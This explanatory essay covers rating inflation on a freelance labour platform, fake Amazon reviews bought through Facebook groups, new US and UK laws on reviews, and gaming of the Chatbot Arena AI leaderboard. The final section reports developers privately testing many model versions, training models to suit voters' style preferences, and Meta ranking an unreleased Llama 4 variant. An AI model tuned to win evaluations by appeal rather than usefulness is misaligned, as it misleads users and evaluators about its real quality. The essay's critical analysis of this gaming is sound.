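The platform also began asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. At first it asked whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not", but fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower.

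Of the employers who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars, and more than half of these gave a top score of over 4.75. Almost no employers who would definitely hire the worker again gave a low public score, and 95.7% of them gave one in the top range.

In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly. Nine months is a short period, and private raters may have become stricter, but stricter standards would not explain why dissatisfied employers gave good public ratings.

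### How leniency spreads

Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings inflate because giving a bad one can be unpleasant for the employer. A bad public rating reduces a worker's chances of finding other jobs, so the employer may feel guilty, or the worker may complain or refuse to help with later questions. Some employers therefore give top marks for poor work, which raises the average. A score that used to be respectable is then below average and harms the worker, so employers become reluctant to give that too. Four stars was above average on the platform in 2007 but a warning sign by 2016.

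Their mathematical model has only two marks, good and bad. The following example uses the worker quality from one of their illustrations, but the dollar amounts are invented. A successful job is worth $100 to an employer, and a failed one is worth nothing. Half the workers are high-quality and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. Employers see a worker's latest mark and pay what they expect the work to be worth.

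If all employers rate honestly, a worker with a good mark has an 80% chance of being high-quality and earns 0.8 × $80 + 0.2 × $20 = $68. A worker with a bad mark earns $32, so the bad mark costs the worker $36 on the next job.

An employer bears some fraction *c* of that cost as guilt or trouble. It also gets a benefit *b* from telling the truth. After a failed job, it gives an honest bad mark only if

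b ≥ c × (pay after a good mark − pay after a bad mark).

Suppose honesty is worth $12 to every employer, and *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the penalty is $36, only employers with *c* up to one-third stay honest. But as others start to lie, a good mark becomes less convincing and the penalty shrinks, so honesty costs less. The market settles at a Nash equilibrium in which half of the employers are honest. The penalty is then $24, so an employer with *c* equal to one-half loses $12 by being honest, the same amount it gains.

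| Employers who report failures honestly | All | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good marks | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance that a worker with a good mark is high-quality | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Pay after a good mark | $68 | $56 | $50 |
| Pay after a bad mark | $32 | $32 | $32 (if anyone gave one) |
| Penalty for a bad mark | $36 | $24 | $18 |

The quality of work is the same in every column. If employers got no benefit from rating honestly, the market would end up in the last column, where a good rating carries no information. Filippas and colleagues think this is the likely outcome when employers are strategic and narrowly self-interested.

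The model doesn't fully match their verbal explanation. They argue that bad marks become more harmful as ratings inflate, but in the model the penalty falls from $36 to $24. Scores still rise gradually, but only because employers don't face the choice until a job goes wrong. The model therefore explains why ratings end up too high, but not why four stars changes from praise to a warning. Explaining that would require a scale with more than two marks.

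An extension in the manuscript's appendix comes closer. In it, low-quality workers sometimes produce a disaster, which employers always report, though they may still cover up ordinary failures. As employers cover up more ordinary failures, disasters account for a larger share of bad marks. If low-quality workers have a disaster on a tenth of their jobs, a worker with a bad mark has a 20% chance of being high-quality when every employer reports honestly, but only about a 10% chance when one employer in ten reports ordinary failures.

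### Retaliation or reluctance to harm?

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious rival explanation, because when both sides rate each other, a worker who gets a bad rating could give one in return. The labour platform prevents this by giving both sides 14 days to submit ratings and revealing them together, or at the end of that period if only one side has responded. Workers can still complain or criticize the employer elsewhere. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) reports that in the platform's own surveys, some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the worker.

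The platform unintentionally tested the two motives in March 2015, when it began showing future employers each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers could not tell who gave which score. Employers who feared only retaliation would therefore have had little reason to change their private scores, while those who wanted to avoid harming workers would have had a new reason to raise them.

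The scores began to rise immediately, while the satisfaction expressed in written comments changed little. Relative to the scores predicted from the comments, private scores rose by about 0.13 points on average. In the researchers' preferred estimate, they jumped by about 0.07 points and then rose by 0.011 points a month.

This is good evidence that fear of retaliation isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for guilt in particular. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score mattered, which would pressure employers even without a threat. Workers who lobbied for scores they hadn't earned would also be gaming the system.

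The 2019 working paper projected that the average private score would reach the maximum in about seven years if it kept rising at the same rate. That projection deserves little weight because, in the researchers' own model, inflation slows as it approaches equilibrium.

Buyers also seem to be more lenient when rating a person than a product. Ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out than those of personal services, and Godes and Silva found that Amazon reviews became more negative over time. This fits the explanation that buyers are lenient to avoid hurting the person they rate. But Li and Hitt found another possible reason for the decline, which is that a product's earliest buyers are often the people who like it most.

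Reviewers' experience may also affect how much they inflate ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* divides a platform's reviewers into newcomers, inflators and veterans, and finds that newcomers are less likely to inflate their ratings because they have not yet absorbed the community's habits. On the labour platform, however, first-time employers' scores also rose over the years, perhaps because they had learned the usual standard from similar sites. Simulations of rating systems in *Lake Wobegon and the Panopticon* (Slee, 2025) also point to a difference between social and purely transactional exchange.

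### What buyers can still learn

Inflated ratings can still be informative if employers see enough of them. In the equilibrium above, high-quality workers get a bad mark on 10% of jobs and low-quality workers on 40%. An employer who sees 25 marks and trusts workers with no more than five bad ones will judge about 97% of workers correctly. If all employers rated honestly, seven marks would give the same accuracy. Inflation therefore does the most harm when workers have short records, and it gives low-quality workers more jobs before employers can recognize them.

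Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, reach a similarly hopeful result for eBay, where the median seller has 100% positive feedback. In their model, calibrated to eBay data, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type is above 95% after 25 transactions. The result depends on how they model buyers' decisions to leave a rating, but it shows that a rating system can still be useful when averages are very high.

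Filippas and colleagues present evidence that the labour platform's scores have become less informative over time. When most scores are exactly five stars, no statistical adjustment can separate excellent work from acceptable work. Inflation also makes old scores hard to compare with new ones, although the platform reduces this problem by giving the most prominence to scores from the last six months.

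Even honest ratings depend on price as well as service. *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation* finds that a 1% rise in menu prices lowers a restaurant's average rating by 3–5% on a large ordering platform, so a restaurant could improve its rating by cutting prices without improving its food. Stricter raters would not solve this problem or the one described in *Beyond the Stars* (2026), which is that average ratings may not make buyers better off when their tastes differ, because the average mixes the experiences of people who want different things.

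### Redesigns and their results

Platforms have had mixed success in making it easier to rate honestly. When eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings in return, its ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied, according to research by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl that Filippas and colleagues cite. Airbnb's switch to revealing both sides' reviews at the same time had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%, according to Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz. These results suggest that removing the threat of retaliation can help, but that many people still won't give a bad rating to someone they have dealt with in person.

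Some design choices make it harder to give an honest low rating. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* reported that Uber would require riders to explain any rating below five stars. Explanations can help Uber learn what went wrong, but a rider in a hurry can avoid the extra step by giving five stars.

Letting sellers reply to reviews may also discourage criticism. Proserpio and Zervas found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after they started responding, perhaps because unhappy guests expected the hotel to scrutinize what they wrote. Chevalier, Dover and Mayzlin, however, found that responses can encourage negative reviews, because guests think the hotel is paying attention.

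Platforms can also reward honest raters, as Yelp does with badges for its top reviewers. Or they can limit the number of top marks, as the US Army does by allowing senior raters to call no more than half of their officers "most qualified". Limits work less well in a marketplace, because a buyer typically rates one seller at a time and may never rate enough of them to fill a quota. Filippas and colleagues expect that adding levels at the top of the scale would help only until raters inflate those too.

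The American Association for Physician Leadership has published a proposal to adjust ratings for how strict each reviewer is and to discount suspiciously glowing reviews that sellers have paid for. The adjustment would work best for reviewers who give a range of scores, because if someone gives every worker five stars, no adjustment can reveal which ones were better.

A platform can also change how it displays ratings. *The Psychology of Feedback Design* (Soykoth and Pahuja, 2025) explains that people can judge the same performance differently depending on whether they see individual scores or an updated average. For example, a worker who gets one star after 100 five-star ratings still has an average of 4.96. A list of recent scores would make the failure much easier to notice, but the one-star rating would also hurt the worker more, so employers would be more reluctant to give it.

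Operators could at least measure the problem by comparing scores with written comments, as Filippas, Horton and Golden's slides on *Reputation Inflation* suggest. The comparison is useful partly because comments have little effect on a worker's prospects. If a platform ranked workers by the tone of their reviews, employers would have the same reason to soften their comments as they now have to raise scores.

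## Fake reviews bought by Amazon sellers

Many Amazon sellers pay for high ratings. They find shoppers in Facebook groups, ask them to buy a product and give it five stars, and then refund the price. In the formula M = G + X, these sellers are buying X. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed this trade as it happened and tracked the products on Amazon before, during and after it. Sherry He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023), contains a long version of the study.

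### What a five-star review is worth

A good review can persuade shoppers who see it, and it may also raise sales by moving the product up Amazon's search results. Amazon keeps its ranking formula secret, but *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short summary of work by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, says that ratings and review counts probably both matter. A product near the top gets more buyers, some of whom leave reviews that may push it higher still.

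The main cost of a fake review is the product itself. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the $25 plus sales tax (6.56% on average) and a 2.9% PayPal fee. Amazon's commission is 8% in some categories and 15% in most others. At 8%, the seller receives $23 from the reviewer's purchase. The table compares this product with one that costs $20 to make.

| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
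|---|---|---|
| Refund to the reviewer | $27.37 | $27.37 |
| Received from Amazon | −$23.00 | −$23.00 |
| Cost of making the product | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Total cost of one review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

In general,

break-even sales = (1 − margin + tax + PayPal fee + commission) / (margin − commission),

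where each term is a share of the price and the margin is what remains after the cost of making the product. The price itself drops out. With an 8% commission, a seller whose product costs about 37% of its price breaks even after a single extra sale. He and colleagues say that cheap Chinese imports often have margins of roughly this size.

If the $15 product is cheaper to make because it is worse, its seller gains more from fake reviews. But the calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, and it assumes that a review brings in as many buyers for a bad product as for a good one.

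### Recruiting on Facebook

The researchers found the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020 they counted about 23 active groups a day. Each group had an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. Adding up the groups overstates the size of the market, because the same people often joined several. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon came back.

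Sellers posted photos of their products with words such as "need reviews" and arranged deals by private message. To avoid detection, they told the reviewer which words to search for on Amazon and how to recognize the product, instead of sending a link. Once the five-star review appeared, they refunded the purchase. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

These reviews are hard to tell from real ones. The reviewer has bought the product, so Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase", though many reviewers never used the product and some never opened the box. Sellers recruited people in the United States who had reviewed products before, and encouraged them to write at length and add photos.

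From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the Facebook groups, picked products more or less at random and found them on Amazon. The sample came to about 1,500 products. The researchers dated each product's campaign by the first and last Facebook posts they saw for it. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but some ran for months, which raised the average to 23 days.

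The products already had good ratings when the campaigns started, averaging 4.4 stars compared with 4.2 for products in the same search results, although earlier campaigns may have raised that average. Half had at least 45 reviews, and only 94 started buying reviews in their first month on Amazon. Almost none came from well-known brands. US trademark records identified the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

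### How long the gains lasted

After a seller began a campaign to buy fake reviews, the product's new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. That average began to fall back after two weeks, but reviews kept arriving faster than before for more than a month. Products also moved up in the search results and had lost little of that gain two months after the campaign ended.

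Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Amazon doesn't publish unit sales, so the research assistants put more and more units of a product in a shopping cart until Amazon told them how many were in stock. They repeated this every two days and treated the drop in stock as sales. The researchers estimated sales from Amazon's best-seller rank for periods without these counts.

None of this proves that the reviews caused the sales. Many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. They also tended to start campaigns after their sales had been falling, so sales might have recovered anyway.

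### Sellers who paid and got nothing

Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when for a short time it deleted far more suspicious reviews than usual, and did so without its normal delay of weeks or months. Sellers who had just begun to buy reviews therefore got little for their money. They had tried the same thing as the other sellers in the sample, so their products suggest what happens to sales when a campaign fails.

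The researchers found 78 products whose campaigns began around the time of the purge and compared them with the 1,412 others. The 78 were older and had lower recent ratings, so the researchers matched the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews, which left 48 of the 78 and 987 of the others. They then measured how much each group's sales rank changed after its campaigns began and attributed the difference between the two changes to the fake reviews, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

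The best seller in a category has rank 1, so a lower number is better. For the unlucky products, the rank number rose by 22%. For the others, it ended up 31% lower than if it had also risen by 22%. A product ranked 10,000th would thus have slipped to about 12,200th without the reviews but climbed to about 8,400th with them. He and colleagues call this net improvement of 16% the overall effect, but the 31% is a better measure of what the reviews achieved because it accounts for the fall in sales that would otherwise have happened.

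Several checks support the result. Prices, coupons and advertising did not change significantly in either group. The purge targeted particular reviewers rather than particular products, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with invented purge dates. But 48 products is a small comparison group, and the purge came just as the United States was going into lockdown. The method corrects for events that affect all products equally in a given week, but the pandemic affected some products more than others. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its exact size is less certain.

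### Advertising or deception?

Some economists had argued that fake reviews might do little harm. In theories of advertising by Phillip Nelson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, makers of good products gain more from advertising than makers of bad ones, because satisfied customers come back or tell their friends. Fake reviews might work the same way for a good new product facing the *cold-start problem*, in which people don't buy a product because it has no reviews, so it doesn't get any.

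Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that good sellers will buy most of the fake reviews if each additional star adds more sales than the one before. Suppose going from three stars to four adds 10 sales a week and going from four to five adds 50. A seller whose product deserves four stars then gains five times as much from an extra star as one whose product deserves three. Sherry He and colleagues think Amazon's search results could plausibly produce such a pattern. But a poor product with a high margin needs fewer extra sales to cover the cost of fake reviews, which gives its seller more reason to buy them.

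After the sellers stopped paying for reviews, the average new rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Sales fell too. Genuine buyers should have kept rating good products highly, so the drop suggests that the products were not good.

Fake five-star reviews make one-star reviews a smaller share of the total. Part of the rise in that share therefore came from the fakes stopping, and would have happened even if genuine buyers were as happy as before. But the later average rating of 4.1 was also below the 4.3 from before the campaigns, so genuine buyers had become less satisfied, unless earlier fake reviews had inflated the 4.3.

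One-star reviews increased most for the newest products. Among those listed for less than 60 days, more than 20% of new ratings were one star two months after the campaign. The researchers conclude that sellers weren't using fake reviews to launch good products. But of the products with at most four months on Amazon and at most eight reviews, 83% had a perfect average before their campaigns, so their ratings could only go down.

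The sales rank of these same products improved by about 40% in the first two weeks, compared with 21% for the rest. Fake reviews therefore helped sellers with the cold-start problem, but later ratings suggest that many of the products were of poor quality.

The researchers also trained a program to tell one-star reviews written after a campaign from those written about the same products before it. The version they report in detail was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money" pointed to the later reviews, while the earlier ones mentioned details of particular products, such as duvets and milk frothers. This fits the idea that buyers felt cheated on quality, but the evidence is weak because the program was only modestly accurate.

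Some buyers may have given a mediocre product one star to bring down a rating they thought was too high, but even they had probably paid too much or missed a better product. Fake reviews seem to usually deceive buyers, at least when sellers recruit reviewers in groups that outsiders can find. Sellers with better products or well-known brands may buy reviews through more private channels.

### Deleting reviews, banning sellers and suing brokers

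Amazon eventually deleted an average of 43% of the reviews on products in the sample. It seems to have targeted the fake ones well, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer texts than the rest, as the sellers had requested. But half of the deleted reviews had been online for at least 53 days, far longer than most campaigns lasted, so the seller had already made the extra sales. Faster deletion would help, as the March 2020 purge showed.

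Deletion can also hurt honest reviewers. Amazon removed 23% of the reviews on competing products, counting only products that the researchers had not seen in the Facebook groups. Either many sellers of these products were buying reviews elsewhere, or Amazon was deleting a lot of genuine ones.

Deleting fake reviews leaves the seller with gains that a penalty can take away. He et al. did not see Amazon ban sellers, remove products or lower their search position for buying reviews. They suggest that buying reviews could become highly unprofitable if Amazon demoted a product when it deleted the product's fake reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, also calls for demotion, along with bans and public warnings.

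Harsher penalties could give sellers a reason to buy reviews for their rivals. Buying one-star reviews for a competitor on Amazon makes little sense now. A review of a $25 product would cost the full $27.37, the rival would profit from the sale, and the customers it lost might go to any of dozens of other sellers. But if Amazon banned products for suspicious positive reviews, a seller could buy ten obviously fake five-star reviews for a rival for about $274 and hope to get it banned. Amazon would need evidence of who had paid, which is mostly in Facebook messages and PayPal records.

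Suing brokers, who organize reviews for many sellers, could prevent many fake reviews. However, many of those involved are abroad, and Osborne finds that brokers have kept up with detection by developing better ways to evade it. Many sellers also recruit reviewers on Facebook themselves, without a broker.

Amazon has mixed incentives to stop fake reviews, as Uber does with manipulated surges. It earns a commission on the reviewer's purchase and on every sale the review brings in, but it loses if shoppers stop trusting the site. Amazon said it spent over $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people in 2019 to fight fraud and abuse. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against it.

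### New laws in the United States and Britain

In August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued a rule on reviews that took effect that October. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six prohibited practices:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews as an insider, such as a manager or employee, without saying so
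- running a supposedly independent review site that the business controls
- suppressing negative reviews
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity.

The deals on Facebook break the second of these even if the reviewer likes the product. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. If each review counts as a violation, a seller who spent less than $400 on 20 reviews could owe more than $1 million. But this penalty will deter few sellers if the FTC rarely brings a case or can't collect from companies abroad.

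Enforcement started slowly. The FTC took its first public step on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, as Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports. In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children grow taller. The FTC alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake reviews for local repair businesses that did not exist.

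Both companies are also accused of more basic deception, about what a supplement could do and whether a business existed. It is therefore hard to tell from these cases whether the FTC will pursue an ordinary seller who buys reviews for a real product.

Since April 2025, British law has banned fake reviews, paid reviews that don't disclose the payment, and misleading ways of presenting reviews, such as hiding negative ones. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), sites must at least have ways to detect and investigate suspicious reviews and act on what they find. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can rule that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

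The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) checked more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 of them, 90% of which made changes. In March 2026 it then opened five investigations, described in *Fake and misleading reviews*. The one most similar to Amazon sellers buying reviews is into whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. Another is into whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews.

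The other three investigations concern whether the companies that handle the ratings may have distorted them. The CMA is investigating whether Just Eat's system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers, and whether Autotrader left out one-star reviews that another company, Feefo, had moderated. All five cases were still open in October 2026, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026).

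Amazon and Google had already promised the CMA in 2025 that they would improve their systems for finding fake reviews and punish repeat offenders. Those promises followed investigations under the older law, as TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* explains, so they did not result from the new one.

### Removal figures and AI-written reviews

The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of all reviews submitted, and its software made 91% of the removals (Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026)). It also had 10,338 active consumer warnings on business profiles, 20% more than the year before. Italy's competition authority fined the company €4 million in March 2026 over whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

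Trustpilot's 11% removal figure doesn't show how many fake reviews remain, because the company might have caught nearly all of them or only the ones that were easiest to detect. The CMA cites an estimate that up to half of online reviews are fake. The two figures are so far apart that neither is a good guide to the true share.

Limited English used to make fake reviews by low-paid foreign workers easier for sites to filter, but the CMA now warns shoppers that AI can make fake reviews fluent and convincing. It suggests being wary of text that seems too polished or resembles other reviews. This is weak protection, because honest customers also use AI to tidy up their writing. Osborne finds that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews in general. The CMA's tip to read the three- and four-star reviews is more useful, because the Facebook sellers paid only for five stars.

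AI probably makes less difference to fake reviews on Amazon than on sites that don't require a purchase. In the example above, none of the $19.37 cost of a fake review is for writing it. A seller who used AI would still need someone with a US account and a history of reviews to buy the product. On a site where anyone can post, writing is a larger part of the work, so AI could reduce the cost of a fake review to almost nothing.

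AI gives businesses another reason to care about their reviews. In March 2026 the marketing agency Seer Interactive examined 804,491 answers from four AI services about 1,926 brands. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. Trustpilot commissioned the study and benefits from this result, and the study did not measure whether the answers affected sales. But if shoppers rely on such answers, a fake review can influence people who never read it and so cannot notice that it sounds wrong.

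## AI developers and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

An AI developer can climb Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of AI models, without fake votes. Visitors to the site compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A developer can privately test many versions of a model on the site and release only the one that scored best. It can also train a model to write the kind of answer that voters like. Collecting more votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because voters like the model's style.

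Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It had collected more than 240,000 votes when its founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described it in the paper *Chatbot Arena*. A company now runs the site, which was renamed LMArena and then Arena.

### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B" side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so visitors can't favour a brand.

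A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score that takes account of how strong its opponents were. If R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the scores of two models, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A model's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Models with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64%. Arena's software computes the scores that make the actual votes most probable. People often call these Elo scores, after the chess rating system. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Arena has borrowed only Elo's scale. Unlike Elo, which gives recent games more weight, Bradley–Terry weights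 all votes equally.

The leading models have similar scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. By the formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place, so a small error in a score can move a model several places.

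### Why developers want a high place

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Fleisig and colleagues write that a ranking affects which model users choose, how much publicity a company gets and, ultimately, its revenue. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. This correlation doesn't prove that rank wins customers, because a better model should both rank higher and attract more customers.

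Hays and colleagues assume that a developer that isn't first overall still benefits from leading a narrower group, such as the cheapest models or the *open-weight* ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This would explain why companies submit models that have no chance of beating their own best model.

### Private tests before Llama 4

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had been testing many unreleased models on Arena at once. The developers saw the scores privately and could withdraw any version they didn't want to release. The study drew on about 2 million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these developers and had submitted its own models to Arena.

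To find the private models, the researchers collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from universities. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, but Arena did not dispute the 27 in its published reply.

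Developers also learned what Arena's visitors ask from the data they received. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while one from Reka, a startup, appeared in at most 3.3%. Developers also received prompts through private versions of their models. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

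### How much luck adds to a score

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model that are all equally good. Each version's score contains some random error because only a limited number of people voted on it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the N scores exceeds the true value on average by

excess = e<sub>N</sub> × standard error,

where the standard error is the typical size of the random error and e<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for five versions and 2.0 for 27.

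The standard error of a model's score shrinks as votes accumulate. For closely matched models, the rating formula puts it at about 347 / √votes, ignoring ties and errors in the opponents' scores. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
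|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

At 3 points per place, an excess of 22 points is worth about seven places. This is regressional Goodhart, the failure that comes from noise, but here the developer increases it by drawing repeatedly.

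Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Given the errors in both scores, two identical models would score at least this far apart about a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can choose between the two scores will pick the higher one. Two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

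When versions differ, private testing also finds a better one. If 27 versions receive 1,000 votes each and their true differences are as large as the random errors, the winner will score about 31 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. To produce the first gain, the versions' scores would have to vary several times as much as they would from noise alone, and to produce the second, more than twice as much. Most of the gain would then reflect voters' real preference for the winning version.

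After the model's release, new voters judge it, and their errors are independent of the earlier voters' errors. If Arena combines 1,000 private votes with 3,000 new ones, an excess of 22 points falls to 5.5, and it disappears if Arena drops the private votes. But companies announce their rank on the day of release, when the score is still inflated and the publicity is probably most valuable.

### Training a model to please voters

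When a developer picks the luckiest of several equal versions of a model, its score falls back as more votes come in. Training a model on what voters like produces a lasting gain, because it changes the answers and voters really do prefer the new ones. In the formula M = G + X, luck and an appealing style that helps nobody both count as X, while training that makes answers more useful adds to G.

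Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena data could help. They trained three copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters, small for the time, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They gave each copy 500 English prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test set drawn from difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

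| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Relative gain | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 82% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112% | 65.9% |

The "up to 112%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the model's win rate against one small opponent, from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI judged the comparisons, not human voters, and the figure isn't a gain in Arena score.

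Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because training on good chat answers might make a model more useful without improving its exam results, and the researchers trained only one model on each mixture. Arena's repeated prompts are a better reason to expect some overfitting. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word, so a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's.

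Genuine gains can also leave some users worse off. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how developers divide their spending among different abilities, and finds that a shared benchmark can lead them all to invest in the same ones. Users with unusual needs could then have fewer good models to choose from.

### What Arena replied

Arena's operators argued that private testing benefits everyone because developers usually have several versions of a model, and votes from real users help them release the best one. The operators also argued that luck matters little because new votes keep arriving, and estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is slightly less than the 14 points in the table above and far less than the 100 in the researchers' simulation. The operators called the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrary.

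Arena's operators denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they made more models. Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

Some of the dispute is about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave 40.9% instead. The revised paper gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total close to Arena's number. Arena was also right that improving on ArenaHard is not the same as improving on Arena.

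Three disagreements are harder to settle:

- *Whether everyone knew.* Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers could test several variants, so the existing one presumably did not.
- *Whether Arena followed its own rules on how often to show each model.* Singh and colleagues say the rates contradicted its stated policy. Arena says the policy allowed it to show the best models more often, for the sake of visitors.
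- *How much Meta and Google gained.* The researchers never saw the scores of the private models, so they could only simulate the benefit.

Arena's argument about fresh votes seems right for scores that are a few months old. It is a weaker defense of selective disclosure at launch, and it doesn't apply to models trained to appeal to voters.

### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by the blog thezvi, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. That version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had not released it, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. On 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which noted that the differences between scores were often marginal.

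Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental and described it as optimized for conversation. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise) notes that Chatbot Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions at the time. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to tighten its policy.

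According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun said when he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was highly critical of Meta by then, but this part of his account fits what LMArena had said.

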